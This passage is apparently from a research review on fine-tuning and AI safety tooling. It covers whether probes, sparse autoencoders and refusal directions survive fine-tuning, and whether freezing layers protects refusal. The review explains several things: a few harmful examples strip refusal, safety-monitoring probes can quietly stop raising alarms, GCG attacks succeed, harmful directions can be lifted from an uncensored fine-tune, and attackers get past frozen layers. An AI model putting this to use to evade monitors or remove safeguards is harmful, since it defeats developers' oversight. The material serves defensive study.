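Fine-tuning can also create weaknesses, so testing the base model isn't enough. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, studied Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama 3.1 trained for cybersecurity, on the task of detecting malicious scripts. On an ordinary test of 74 matched pairs, the cybersecurity model was 100% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

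Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that the security model had classified correctly, changing how they looked but not what they did. The security model missed 6 of 44 scripts in one set, 4 of 46 in another and 9 of 63 in a third, while Llama missed none. The security model seems to have learned to associate particular ways of writing a command with malicious code, which helped on ordinary scripts but failed when the wording changed.

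In both models, a few attention heads in layer 12 of 32 carried much of the signal that a script was malicious. In the missed cases that Fetterman examined, those heads still responded, but MLP computation before layer 13 reversed the effect of their signal. Someone who checked only whether the inherited heads still worked could have concluded that the detector was intact.

The comparison with Llama has two weaknesses. First, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct isn't the security model's direct base, because both were derived separately from Llama 3.1 8B. Second, Llama's lower score on the ordinary test came mainly from flagging harmless scripts. A model that flags scripts more readily will miss fewer malicious ones, and the rewritten sets contained no harmless scripts that would have shown its false alarms. The misses were also concentrated in a few kinds of rewriting, so they don't indicate how often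 the security model would fail in practice.

The weakness was hard to fix with instructions. When Fetterman told the security model to judge each script by its overall purpose, it stopped missing one kind of rewritten script but began to miss others. On a subset of 43 scripts, misses rose from 5 to 12.

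## Whether probes, sparse autoencoders and steering directions survive fine-tuning

Probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and steering directions built on a base model often still partly work on its fine-tuned versions, but they can fail in ways the usual checks miss. In the clearest example, probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones after fine-tuning, but many of their yes-or-no classifications became little better than guesses.

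### A probe can rank well and classify badly

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested probes under fine-tuning that removed most of the models' refusals. They used LoRA to fine-tune six chat models, which had learned to refuse harmful requests, on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. After 100 such examples, models that had refused at least 91% of harmful test requests refused at most 6%.

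Before this training, the researchers fitted linear probes to tell harmful prompts from benign ones, using the activation at each prompt's last token. They used 200 prompts of each kind and fitted probes at four relative depths between 0.3 and 0.75. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the same prompts in the fine-tuned models. Three training runs per model gave 72 cases.

They measured ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC was between 0.750 and 0.995 in all 72 cases. But in 49 of them, accuracy at the original threshold was 0.60 or lower, and guessing would give 0.50.

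Both results are possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A linear probe gives an activation $h$ the score $s(h) = w \cdot h + b$ and labels the prompt harmful if the score is above 0. If fine-tuning adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation, every score changes by the same amount:

$$s(h + \delta) = s(h) + w \cdot \delta$$

Suppose this amount is −4:

| | Scores of benign prompts | Scores of harmful prompts | AUROC | Accuracy at threshold 0 |
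|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −3, −2, −1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 100% |
| Fine-tuned model | −7, −6, −5 | −3, −2, −1 | 1 | 50% |

Every harmful prompt still scores higher than every benign one, but the probe now labels all six prompts as benign. Moving the threshold to −4 would make the probe classify them all correctly again. CKA ignores such shifts, so it would not detect this change either.

The real probes seem to have failed in much the same way. Across the 72 cases, accuracy was lower where the average score moved further, with a rank correlation of −0.80. In another test, with 200 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones, some probes had an accuracy of 0.33 or 0.34, which is what a probe gets by labelling nearly everything benign. A company monitoring with such a probe would see almost no alarms and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

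### Moving the threshold

Lee and colleagues tried to repair the probes by moving only the threshold. They used benign prompts alone, which are easy for a developer to collect, and set the threshold so that 5% of 100 benign prompts scored above it. They then tested the probes on 200 harmful prompts and another 100 benign ones. Accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.97 across four models. These are the ranges over three training runs for three of the models:

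| Relative depth | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.30 | 0.81–0.89 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.84–0.94 |
| About 0.45 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.81–0.92 |
| About 0.60 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.45–0.73 |
| About 0.75 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.76–0.83 |

Labelling every prompt harmful would score 0.67 on this test, so some of the later-layer probes were still of little use. Probes at the two earlier depths did better in all three models. In Llama, moving the threshold raised accuracy in eight of twelve cases and lowered it in the other four.

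These tests reused the probes' training prompts. In a stricter test on Llama, the researchers used separate prompts for training, setting the threshold and testing. AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.942. Moving the threshold raised balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on harmful prompts and accuracy on benign ones, from 0.602 to 0.713. The recalibrated probes flagged between 4% and 9% of benign prompts. Together with the balanced accuracy, this implies that the probes caught only about half of the harmful prompts.

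A developer also shouldn't recalibrate a probe whose threshold still works. When Lee and colleagues recalibrated the probes for a model fine-tuned on harmless data, balanced accuracy fell at all four depths, by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points.

### Good ranking is weak evidence of safety

The fine-tuned models complied with nearly every harmful request, but their activations still separated harmful prompts from benign ones. To find out where this separation came from, Lee and colleagues trained new probes on three of the original pretrained models, which had not had safety training. These probes had AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for probes trained on the corresponding chat models. Most of the separation was therefore present before any safety training.

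A classifier based only on which words appeared in the prompts, with no language model, reached an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846. The old probes scored above 0.846 in 67 of the 72 cases, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 may be detecting little more than vocabulary. A good ranking can help a developer flag harmful prompts, but it provides very little evidence that the model will refuse them.

### Probes for authorship and truth

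Lee and colleagues' probes read the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. Probes that read earlier tokens may transfer better. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship on models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Probes that read the text's own tokens lost very little performance when moved between the two versions.

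The study measured this loss in d′, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by their spread. Averaged across models, the loss was at most 0.15 at every depth. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a drop in d′ from 2 to 1.85 lowers AUROC from about 0.92 to 0.90. The largest loss in any one model and layer was 0.54, in the top layers of OLMo 2. From the same starting point, that would lower AUROC to about 0.85. But d′, like AUROC, doesn't depend on the threshold, so these results don't show whether the old thresholds would still have worked.

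In four of the six model families, authorship was harder to detect at the last token after post-training, on at least one set of texts. This was true even when probes were trained and tested on the same version of the model, so retraining a probe wouldn't fully solve the problem. Moving the probe to an earlier token might work better.

For truth, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared an original probe with new ones trained on 30 versions of a model, each fine-tuned to play a different persona. Each new probe learned from the same true and false statements as the original. The old and new probes pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97, and the new ones were about 96% accurate in cross-validation. The researchers then scored the same 14,400 statements with each combination of model and probe. These are the average scores:

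| | Original probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Persona model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

Fine-tuning the model lowered the original probe's average score by 0.35, while replacing the probe without changing the model lowered the average by 0.43. Two probes with almost the same direction can therefore give quite different scores, partly because cosine similarity leaves out the constant $b$. A retrained probe still needs its threshold set again, and a change in average score isn't by itself evidence that fine-tuning has changed how the model represents truth.

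### Sparse autoencoders usually transfer, with exceptions

Chopra used frozen SAEs to measure how much fine-tuning changes a model. Someone who wants to go on using an old SAE to interpret the fine-tuned model has a different question, which is whether it still describes the activations well. Researchers usually test this in two ways. One is explained variance, the share of the activations' squared length that the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ captures:

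$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{mean}\,\|h\|^2}$$

The other is to replace $h$ with $\hat{h}$ while the model runs and measure how much worse it predicts text. This added loss reflects how much of the missing information the later layers needed.

By the second test, SAEs transfer well from several base models to their chat versions. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, tested SAEs on 1,024 responses from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Those trained on the base model added almost as little loss as those trained on the instruction-tuned model. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested one SAE on both the base and chat versions of the smaller Gemma 2 2B, using 409,000 tokens of web text. The SAE added 0.8631 to the base model's loss and 0.8860 to the chat model's.

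The two figures differ by less than 3%, but both are large. If the loss is in the usual units (natural logarithms), adding 0.86 multiplies perplexity by about 2.4. So the SAE transferred with almost no further damage, but its reconstruction had already lost a lot of the information the base model uses. Since a small difference may only mean that the SAE works equally badly in both models, it is useful to check the added loss in each.

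SAEs can also fail to transfer. Instruction training changed the weights of the first-generation Gemma 2B unusually much, and SAEs trained on either the base or the instruction-trained version reconstruct the other's activations poorly. Even in models where SAEs transfer well, they can fail on a few tokens with extremely long activation vectors, such as the marker at the start of a text.

SAEs trained on a base model also transfer less well in the last layers, at least in one model that works differently from most. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Dream-7B in *DLM-Scope*. Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several steps. They trained SAEs separately on the base model and its instruction-tuned version, then inserted both sets into the instruction-tuned model. The two sets performed almost identically at layers 1, 5, 10, 14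 and 23. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the base model's SAE added much more loss than the other while the model was answering instructions.

This matches the changes in later layers that usually appear in similarity scores. It also suggests that the middle layers are a good place to reuse an SAE, though the early layers did just as well.

### A good reconstruction can miss the features that matter

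Added loss is an average over tokens, so it can be small even when an SAE fails on rare ones. Suppose an SAE misses a feature that triggers refusal. If that feature matters for one token in 1,000, and missing it raises the loss on that token by 3, the average loss rises by only 0.003, much less than the difference between the two Gemma 2 2B models.

*Gemma Scope* suggests that transfer may look so good because fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features. Fine-tuning may also add some chat features that have little effect on predicting ordinary text. In Galichin and colleagues' refusal experiment, for example, the old dictionary still fitted the chat model, but the features that mattered for refusal had changed. A developer may therefore be able to keep the dictionary, but should check again which features respond to the behaviour of interest.

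A monitor can also use the change in an old tool's readings as its signal. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes such a method for detecting emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly more generally. At each checkpoint $k$, the method averages the activations for 115 neutral prompts and passes the average through a small SAE trained only on the base model. It then subtracts the base model's reading and divides by the length of the base model's average activation:

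$$\Delta z^{(k)} = \frac{z^{(k)} - z^{(0)}}{\|\bar{h}^{(0)}\|}$$

A statistical model uses these 256 numbers to estimate how misaligned the checkpoint is. The SAE never has to be retrained, but this saves only seconds of training, and the statistical model still needs 100 to 160 calibration checkpoints for each base model.

### A refusal direction can outlast its best layer

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a base model's refusal direction to repair its fine-tuned versions. The base models were two safety-trained chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Gemma-2-9B-it. Other developers had fine-tuned them for medicine, law or finance, which can weaken refusal even when the training data is harmless.

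The researchers computed candidate refusal directions at each layer and at several token positions, by the same subtraction of averages that Galichin and colleagues used. They then tested the candidates on other prompts. The best direction had to suppress refusal when removed and cause it when added. Repeating this search on the fine-tuned models gave a different layer or token position in all five cases:

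| Base model | Fine-tuned for | Best layer, base → fine-tuned | Best token, counting from the prompt's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Medicine | 14 → 13 | 1st → 5th |
| Llama-2 | Law | 14 → 12 | 1st → 2nd |
| Llama-2 | Finance | 14 → 12 | 1st → 5th |
| Gemma-2 | Medicine | 31 → 21 | 1st → 1st |
| Gemma-2 | Finance | 31 → 31 | 1st → 5th |

The search used only 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts to choose among the candidates, so a move of one or two layers might be chance. Repeating the search with other prompts would show how much the choice varies. The ten-layer move in the medical Gemma model is less likely to be chance.

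The researchers next asked whether to use the old direction or the new one, and at which layer. They changed the medical Llama model's attention and MLP output weights to strengthen the chosen direction, then measured how often GCG succeeded. GCG is an automated search for text that defeats refusal when added to a prompt. Before any repair, it succeeded on 31% of requests.

| Direction strengthened | At the base model's best layer | At the fine-tuned model's best layer |
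|---|---|---|
| From the base model | 20% | 4% |
| From the fine-tuned model | 27% | 25% |

The old direction worked best when applied at the new layer. Reusing both the old direction and the old layer would have given much less protection, and computing a new direction from the fine-tuned model would have given hardly any.

Chhabra and colleagues looked for the reason at layer 13 of the medical model. The layer's output along each direction was about a quarter weaker than in the base model. Most of this loss came from earlier layers and almost none from changes to layer 13's own output weights, so looking for the largest weight change would have missed the source. The old direction seems to have worked better because, at the last token of the prompt, strengthening it affected harmful prompts much more than harmless ones. Strengthening the new direction was much less selective.

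However, the old direction came from the last token and the new one from the fifth-to-last, so token position may explain some of the advantage. A fairer comparison would also strengthen a direction taken from the fine-tuned model's last token.

### How much refusal the direction restores

The full repair method changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding

$$\alpha \, r \, r^\top \Pi W$$

where $r$ is the base model's refusal direction, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\Pi$ keeps the output directions that are most active on harmful prompts. If $h$ was the matrix's old output for some input, its new output is

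$$h' = h + \alpha \, (r \cdot \Pi h) \, r$$

The repair therefore adds more of the refusal direction where the output already contains some of it. It can strengthen a weak refusal signal, but it has almost no effect if the signal is absent.

These are the attack success rates before and after the repair. The last column comes from harmful requests specific to medicine, law or finance, without an added attack.

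| Fine-tuned model | GCG attack | Harmful requests from the same field |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 31% → 6% | 28.78% → 11.56% |
| Llama-2, law | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama-2, finance | 62% → 47% | 8.45% → 7.05% |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.44% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 66% → 1% | 71.83% → 7.04% |

On 1,000 harmless instructions, the share that each model wrongly refused rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. The old direction can still be useful after ordinary specialised training, though more reliably in the Gemma models than in the Llama ones. The comparison doesn't include the two original chat models, so it can't show how much of their resistance the repair recovered. The researchers also adjusted the repair's strength and rank for each fine-tuned model, so developers can't apply one setting to every model.

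Lee and colleagues had much less success with a similar idea. They wrote the original refusal direction back into the activations of a harmfully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, but this restored little refusal. They also tried a related repair that reduced the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations to a single direction. It did little for Llama and Yi-1.5-9B but could work in OLMo-2-13B. These tests covered only four training runs.

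The amount of damage may explain the different results. Before repair, Chhabra and colleagues' three Llama models each still refused all 100 ordinary harmful requests and failed only under attack or on specialised requests, whereas Lee and colleagues' models refused almost nothing. Strengthening a direction may be enough when refusal is weak, but not when harmful training has disrupted more of the process that produces it. The studies also used different models and methods, so testing this directly would require applying the same repair to models with increasing amounts of damage.

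### Moving a persona direction back to the base model

Directions can also transfer from a fine-tuned model to its base. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) computed persona vectors by subtracting a model's average activation on responses without a trait from its average on responses with it. This failed for the trait "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, because the model refused to write the evil responses.

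Zeng and colleagues then used a public version of gpt-oss-20b that someone had fine-tuned to comply with almost any request. Its responses averaged 56 out of 100 for evil when it was instructed to be evil, and 4 when it was instructed not to be. They computed a direction from these responses and added it to the activations of the unmodified gpt-oss-20b. At layer 14, with the strongest setting, the unmodified model's average evil score reached 62.

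The effect varied greatly between responses, with a spread of 44 points around that average. This is close to the largest spread possible on a scale from 0 to 100, which suggests that many responses were either very evil or hardly evil at all. In some cases the model began reasoning towards a harmful answer, then returned to its safety policy in its written reasoning and refused.

This result matters for safety because even if a model refuses to demonstrate a behaviour, others may be able to get a direction that produces it from a less cautious fine-tuned version. But the study didn't include random vectors of the same length as a control. A large enough push in many directions can disrupt a model, so it's unclear how much of the effect was specific to this direction. Another limitation is that gpt-oss-20b itself judged the responses, though its scores followed similar trends to those of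 another judge on a third model.

### What to recheck after each fine-tuning run

A developer who wants to keep using an old probe should first check how well it ranks labelled examples from the fine-tuned model, and compare it with a classifier that uses only the text. If the probe ranks them poorly, moving the threshold won't help, and the developer needs a new probe, or a different layer or token position.

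Even if the probe ranks prompts well, its threshold needs a separate test with enough examples to set it accurately. If the developer wants a 5% false alarm rate, a threshold based on 100 benign prompts depends on only about five of them, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. With 1,000 prompts, the likely range narrows to roughly 4% to 6%. The developer also needs harmful prompts to measure how many of them the probe catches.

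Developers should also recheck which layer works best, especially for steering. In the medical Gemma model, the best layer moved from 31 to 21, so a search of only the neighbouring layers would have missed it. The search should cover most of the network and include several token positions. Developers can't simply move an SAE to the new layer, so they may need one for each layer that could become important.

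The last check is whether a steering direction, or an SAE feature used to control behaviour, still has the intended effect. The developer can add and remove it in the fine-tuned model, compare the results with those from a random vector of the same length, and measure both the target behaviour and side effects such as refusals of harmless requests. An accurate probe can't replace this test, because Lee and colleagues' probes still ranked harmful prompts well in models that had almost stopped refusing them.

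## Whether freezing layers protects refusal of harmful requests

Fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples can remove nearly all of a chat model's refusals. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024) reports that ten toxic sentences were enough to make models comply with harmful instructions. Lee and colleagues found that five harmful examples cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from above 0.9 to 0.05 or less. The risk is greatest for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload. In *NLSR* (2025), Yi, Zheng and colleagues try to repair this weakness. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal by accident, as it did in the medical, legal and financial models that Chhabra and colleagues studied.

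If refusal depended on a few layers, a company could freeze them and let customers train the rest. Researchers have found layers that seem central to refusal, but in the most direct tests, freezing them preserved refusal only when the training data contained very few harmful examples.

### How researchers located "safety layers"

In *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) identified a group of adjacent middle layers that they considered crucial for telling malicious questions from ordinary ones. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) later tried to replicate the two-stage method.

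The first stage compares activations. The researchers gave a model 100 harmful and 100 ordinary questions and recorded each layer's activation at the last token. They then drew random pairs of questions and measured the angle between the two activations. For layer $l$, the quantity of interest is

$$\text{gap}_l = \text{mean angle}_l(\text{ordinary, harmful}) - \text{mean angle}_l(\text{ordinary, ordinary})$$

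In the first few layers the gap is close to zero, so the model handles both kinds of question alike. It widens quickly in the middle layers and then levels off. The layers where it widens are the first estimate of the band.

The second stage uses a side effect of safety training, which is that models sometimes refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The researchers multiplied all the weights in a candidate band by a constant and counted how many of 731 such questions the model refused. They assumed that enlarging the weights of safety layers would raise the count, and that including unrelated layers would dilute the effect. So they extended the band one layer at a time and ended it where the count peaked. (With a constant below 1, they looked for the lowest count instead.)

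This gave layers 6 to 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 of 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 6 to 11 of 18 in gemma-2b-it, and 11 to 15 of 32 in Phi-3-mini. According to Baek's seminar slides summarising the paper, the researchers also examined the original pretrained versions of three of these models and concluded that the band emerges during safety training. However, Lee and colleagues' probes could separate harmful from benign prompts almost as well in models without safety training. An average angle between random pairs is a crude measure and may miss information that a trained probe finds.

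Li, Yao and colleagues then froze the band and fine-tuned every other layer. The 2025 version of their paper, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, reports that this preserved much of the models' security, maintained their performance on the new task and took less computation than full fine-tuning.

### Whether other data point to the same layers

Li, Su and colleagues repeated the first stage with nine new sets of harmful questions. In all four models, the gap opened and levelled off at nearly the same layers as before.

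They couldn't reproduce the second stage. The code for counting refusals wasn't available, so they used GPT-4 to judge which answers were refusals, and its judgements agreed closely with a human's. Refusals peaked when the band ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29 in Llama 2, and at 13, 16 or 28 in Llama 3, depending on which harmless questions they used. The published bands end at layers 14 and 12, respectively. There is good evidence for a region where these models begin to separate harmful from ordinary questions, but not for boundaries exact enough for a developer to decide which layers to freeze.

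Methods that select smaller parts of a model have a similar problem. Li, Su and colleagues tested several that pick out individual weights, whole rows or columns of a weight matrix, or, in the case of *NLSR*, weights in a LoRA update. They ran each method on ten datasets and compared the ten selections, $S_0$ to $S_9$:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}$$

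The score is 1 if all ten selections are identical and 0 if no part appears in all of them. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, though *NLSR* scored 0.01 on a Mistral model. Removing the parts that the models also needed for harmless questions lowered the scores further, in one case from 0.62 to 0.16.

This is a strict test, since a weight counts as shared only if it is selected for all ten datasets. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, yet one method that selected 1% scored 0.29. These methods detect something real about the model, but a developer who froze the selected weights would protect a somewhat different set depending on which dataset was used to select them.

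### An early attempt to freeze safety-critical weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that finding the weights behind refusal can be far from enough to protect it. They removed fewer than 3% of the weights in Llama-2-7B-chat, chosen because they mattered for safety but not for other abilities. The model then complied with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally.

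They next froze the most safety-critical weights and fine-tuned the rest on examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. These are the shares of harmful requests that the model complied with afterwards:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

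Freezing weights helped protect refusal after fine-tuning on ten examples but hardly helped after 50, even with two thirds of the weights frozen. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes through the network that bypass the frozen weights. Lee and colleagues' later experiments on whole layers support this explanation.

### The depth at which refusal returns

Lee and colleagues used activation patching on their six harmfully fine-tuned chat models. At one chosen layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's at every token of the prompt and answer. The layers above it kept their fine-tuned weights.

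They repeated this at different layers. If $R(\ell)$ is the refusal rate after patching layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the last layer, the recovery depth is

$$\ell^* = \min \left\{ \ell : R(\ell) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} R(L) \right\}$$

Refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved to later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B after training on 100 harmful examples, the refusal rate was at most 0.05 with layer 12 patched, 0.77 to 0.91 with layer 15 patched, and at least 0.90 with layer 18 patched. The recovery depth was layer 15 in all three training runs. As a control, the researchers inserted the original model's activations from an unrelated benign prompt. Refusal stayed near zero, so the patch worked because of what the activations contained, not because it disrupted the harmful training.

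Across the six models, the average recovery depth after 100 examples ranged from 47% to 81% of the way through the network. It was the same after 50 examples but shallower after the smallest number of examples that removed refusal. The main comparison tested eight layers per model, so it locates the depth only to within three to five layers.

### Freezing every layer up to that depth

If restoring the original activations at layer 15 brings refusal back, a developer might be able to protect refusal by preventing training from changing those activations. Lee and colleagues froze every layer from the first up to each model's estimated recovery depth, then repeated the training with 100 harmful examples.

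They scored the answers in two ways. One counted explicit refusals, meaning coherent answers that opened with a standard phrase such as "I cannot". The other used Llama-Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. The ranges cover three training runs:

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before training | Refusal, none frozen | Refusal, layers frozen | Unsafe, none frozen | Unsafe, layers frozen |
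|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.01–0.06 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 |
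| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 |

Freezing made no difference by the first measure, but by the second it made all six models less harmful, OLMo-2-13B most of all. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had much less effect on the unsafe rate, so the position of the frozen layers mattered.

The two measures disagree because many answers were neither refusals nor useful to an attacker. With the layers frozen, 535 of 1,800 answers contained no standard refusal phrase but were safe according to Llama-Guard, compared with 131 when nothing was frozen. Two thirds of the 535 included a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal company data, Llama repeated the request and added that this was illegal and unethical. The near-zero refusal rates make freezing look slightly less useful than it was.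 Still, five of the six models gave unsafe answers to about half or more of the harmful requests after training, compared with at most 9% for any of the six before training.

The researchers got the same near-zero refusal rates for Llama when they used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. They also froze the bands of layers that Li, Yao and colleagues had published for four other models. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, refusal rates were between 0.00 and 0.19, and freezing an equally wide band higher in the network gave about the same results.

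The training data may explain why Li, Yao and colleagues got better results. The first version of their paper describes the threat as fine-tuning on normal data or on non-malicious data containing a backdoor, whereas Lee and colleagues trained directly on harmful requests with harmful answers. Ordinary data may weaken refusal only as a side effect, while training on harmful answers directly rewards compliance, regardless of which weights are frozen. But the difference in data is probably not the whole explanation, because Baek's slides list harmful data among the original tests, and Wei and colleagues found that freezing individual weights failed to protect refusal even when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary instructions.

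### The recovery point moves above the frozen layers

To see how the models had lost refusal despite the frozen layers, Lee and colleagues repeated the patching experiment on them. They also varied how much of Llama-3.1-8B they froze:

| Layers frozen in Llama-3.1-8B | Recovery depth in each of three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0 to 17 | 28, 27, 27 |
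| 0 to 23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0 to 27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

Freezing the first six layers did not change the recovery depth. Once the frozen region included layer 15, the recovery depth rose to layer 27 or 28.

Freezing layers was bound to move the recovery point, the layer where patching restores refusal. Frozen layers give the same activations as the original model, so patching one of them changes nothing. If the model no longer refuses, only patching a higher layer can restore refusal. The experiment shows how far the recovery point moved. It was about ten layers above the highest frozen layer in Llama and two to nine layers above it in the other models.

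Llama also provides the clearest evidence that freezing caused the move, because in some OLMo-2-7B and Yi-1.5-9B runs without freezing, the recovery depth was already above the region that the researchers later froze.

The researchers also patched in the other direction, with consistent results. When they inserted activations from the partly frozen, harmfully trained Llama into the original at layer 28, the original's refusal rate fell from at least 0.93 to zero. Activations from a harmlessly fine-tuned model left the rate at 0.78 or higher.

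Freezing also concentrated the weight changes in fewer layers. As the researchers froze more of Llama, the total change fell to 0.55 times what it was without freezing, but the average change per trainable matrix rose to 1.57 times.

### Why finding the layers doesn't protect refusal

Let $f_0$ be the original model's lower layers and $g_0$ its upper layers, so that the model's response to a request $x$ is $g_0(f_0(x))$. Harmful training changes both parts, to $f_1$ and $g_1$. Patching combines the original lower layers with the changed upper ones, while freezing makes the upper layers learn again, to become $g_2$:

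| Combination | Response to a harmful request |
|---|---|
| Original model: $g_0(f_0(x))$ | Refuses |
| After harmful training: $g_1(f_1(x))$ | Complies |
| After patching: $g_1(f_0(x))$ | Refuses |
| After training with frozen lower layers: $g_2(f_0(x))$ | Complies |

Patching tests only one set of upper layers, $g_1$, which was trained to work with altered lower layers. Zhou found a similar dependence in instruction-tuned models, whose late layers had much less effect when applied to the base model's activations. Freezing the original lower layers would protect refusal only if they produced it with any upper layers that training could reach, including $g_2$.

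Deleting weights is similarly limited as evidence. It can show that refusal needs certain weights, but not that keeping those weights unchanged will preserve refusal.

Lee and colleagues also tried freezing all but four layers. When only the first four could change, 100 harmful examples still reduced refusal to 0.32 or less in all six models, which suggests that freezing only a middle band would not protect refusal. When only the last four could change, refusal collapsed in five models but stayed between 0.57 and 0.69 in OLMo-2-13B. In three of those five, though, Llama-Guard rated no more than 28% of the answers unsafe, so losing explicit refusal didn't always make a model very harmful.

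With only its last layer trainable, OLMo-2-13B kept a refusal rate of at least 0.90 and gave no unsafe answers. Freezing all the other layers was an effective defence for this model, but a developer would also need to check that training one layer was enough to learn the customer's task.

Repairing the weights after training is not a dependable alternative. One repair worked on several models, but it worked less well after ordinary changes to the training and failed against an attacker who had planned for it.

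### When freezing helps

Freezing can preserve refusal when there are very few harmful examples. Lee and colleagues found that the useful range depends on the model:

| Model | Harmful examples | Refusal, none frozen | Refusal, frozen up to recovery depth | Refusal, same number frozen at other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.16–0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.30–0.50 |
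| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.21–0.52 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.33–0.60 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.80–0.87 |

In Llama, freezing worked with ten examples but failed with 25, although it preserved almost all refusals in OLMo-2-7B with 25. In Yi, freezing either end worked about equally well, probably because it left only eight of the 48 layers trainable.

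A more realistic case is a customer whose mostly harmless data include a few harmful examples by accident. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 100 examples, some of them harmful, with and without freezing layers 0 to 17:

| Share of harmful examples | Refusal, none frozen | Refusal, layers frozen | Unsafe, none frozen | Unsafe, layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00–0.10 | 0.74–0.92 | 0.78–0.94 | 0.08–0.16 |
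| 15% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.82–0.98 | 0.42–0.66 |
| 35% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.64–0.86 |

At 5%, the frozen model kept most of its refusals and still learned the harmless task. Its average prediction error on new answers fell from 1.94 before training to between 1.52 and 1.56, only slightly worse than without freezing. Freezing therefore helps an honest customer, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who can add more harmful examples.

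Even when harmful examples are included by accident, the 5% figure may not hold for larger datasets. Five per cent of 100 examples is five, and freezing also worked with five examples when all the data were harmful. If the number of harmful examples matters more than the percentage, a dataset of 10,000 examples that is 5% harmful would contain 500 of them, and freezing could easily fail. The researchers never used more than 100 harmful examples, so a company with a large dataset would have to test this itself.

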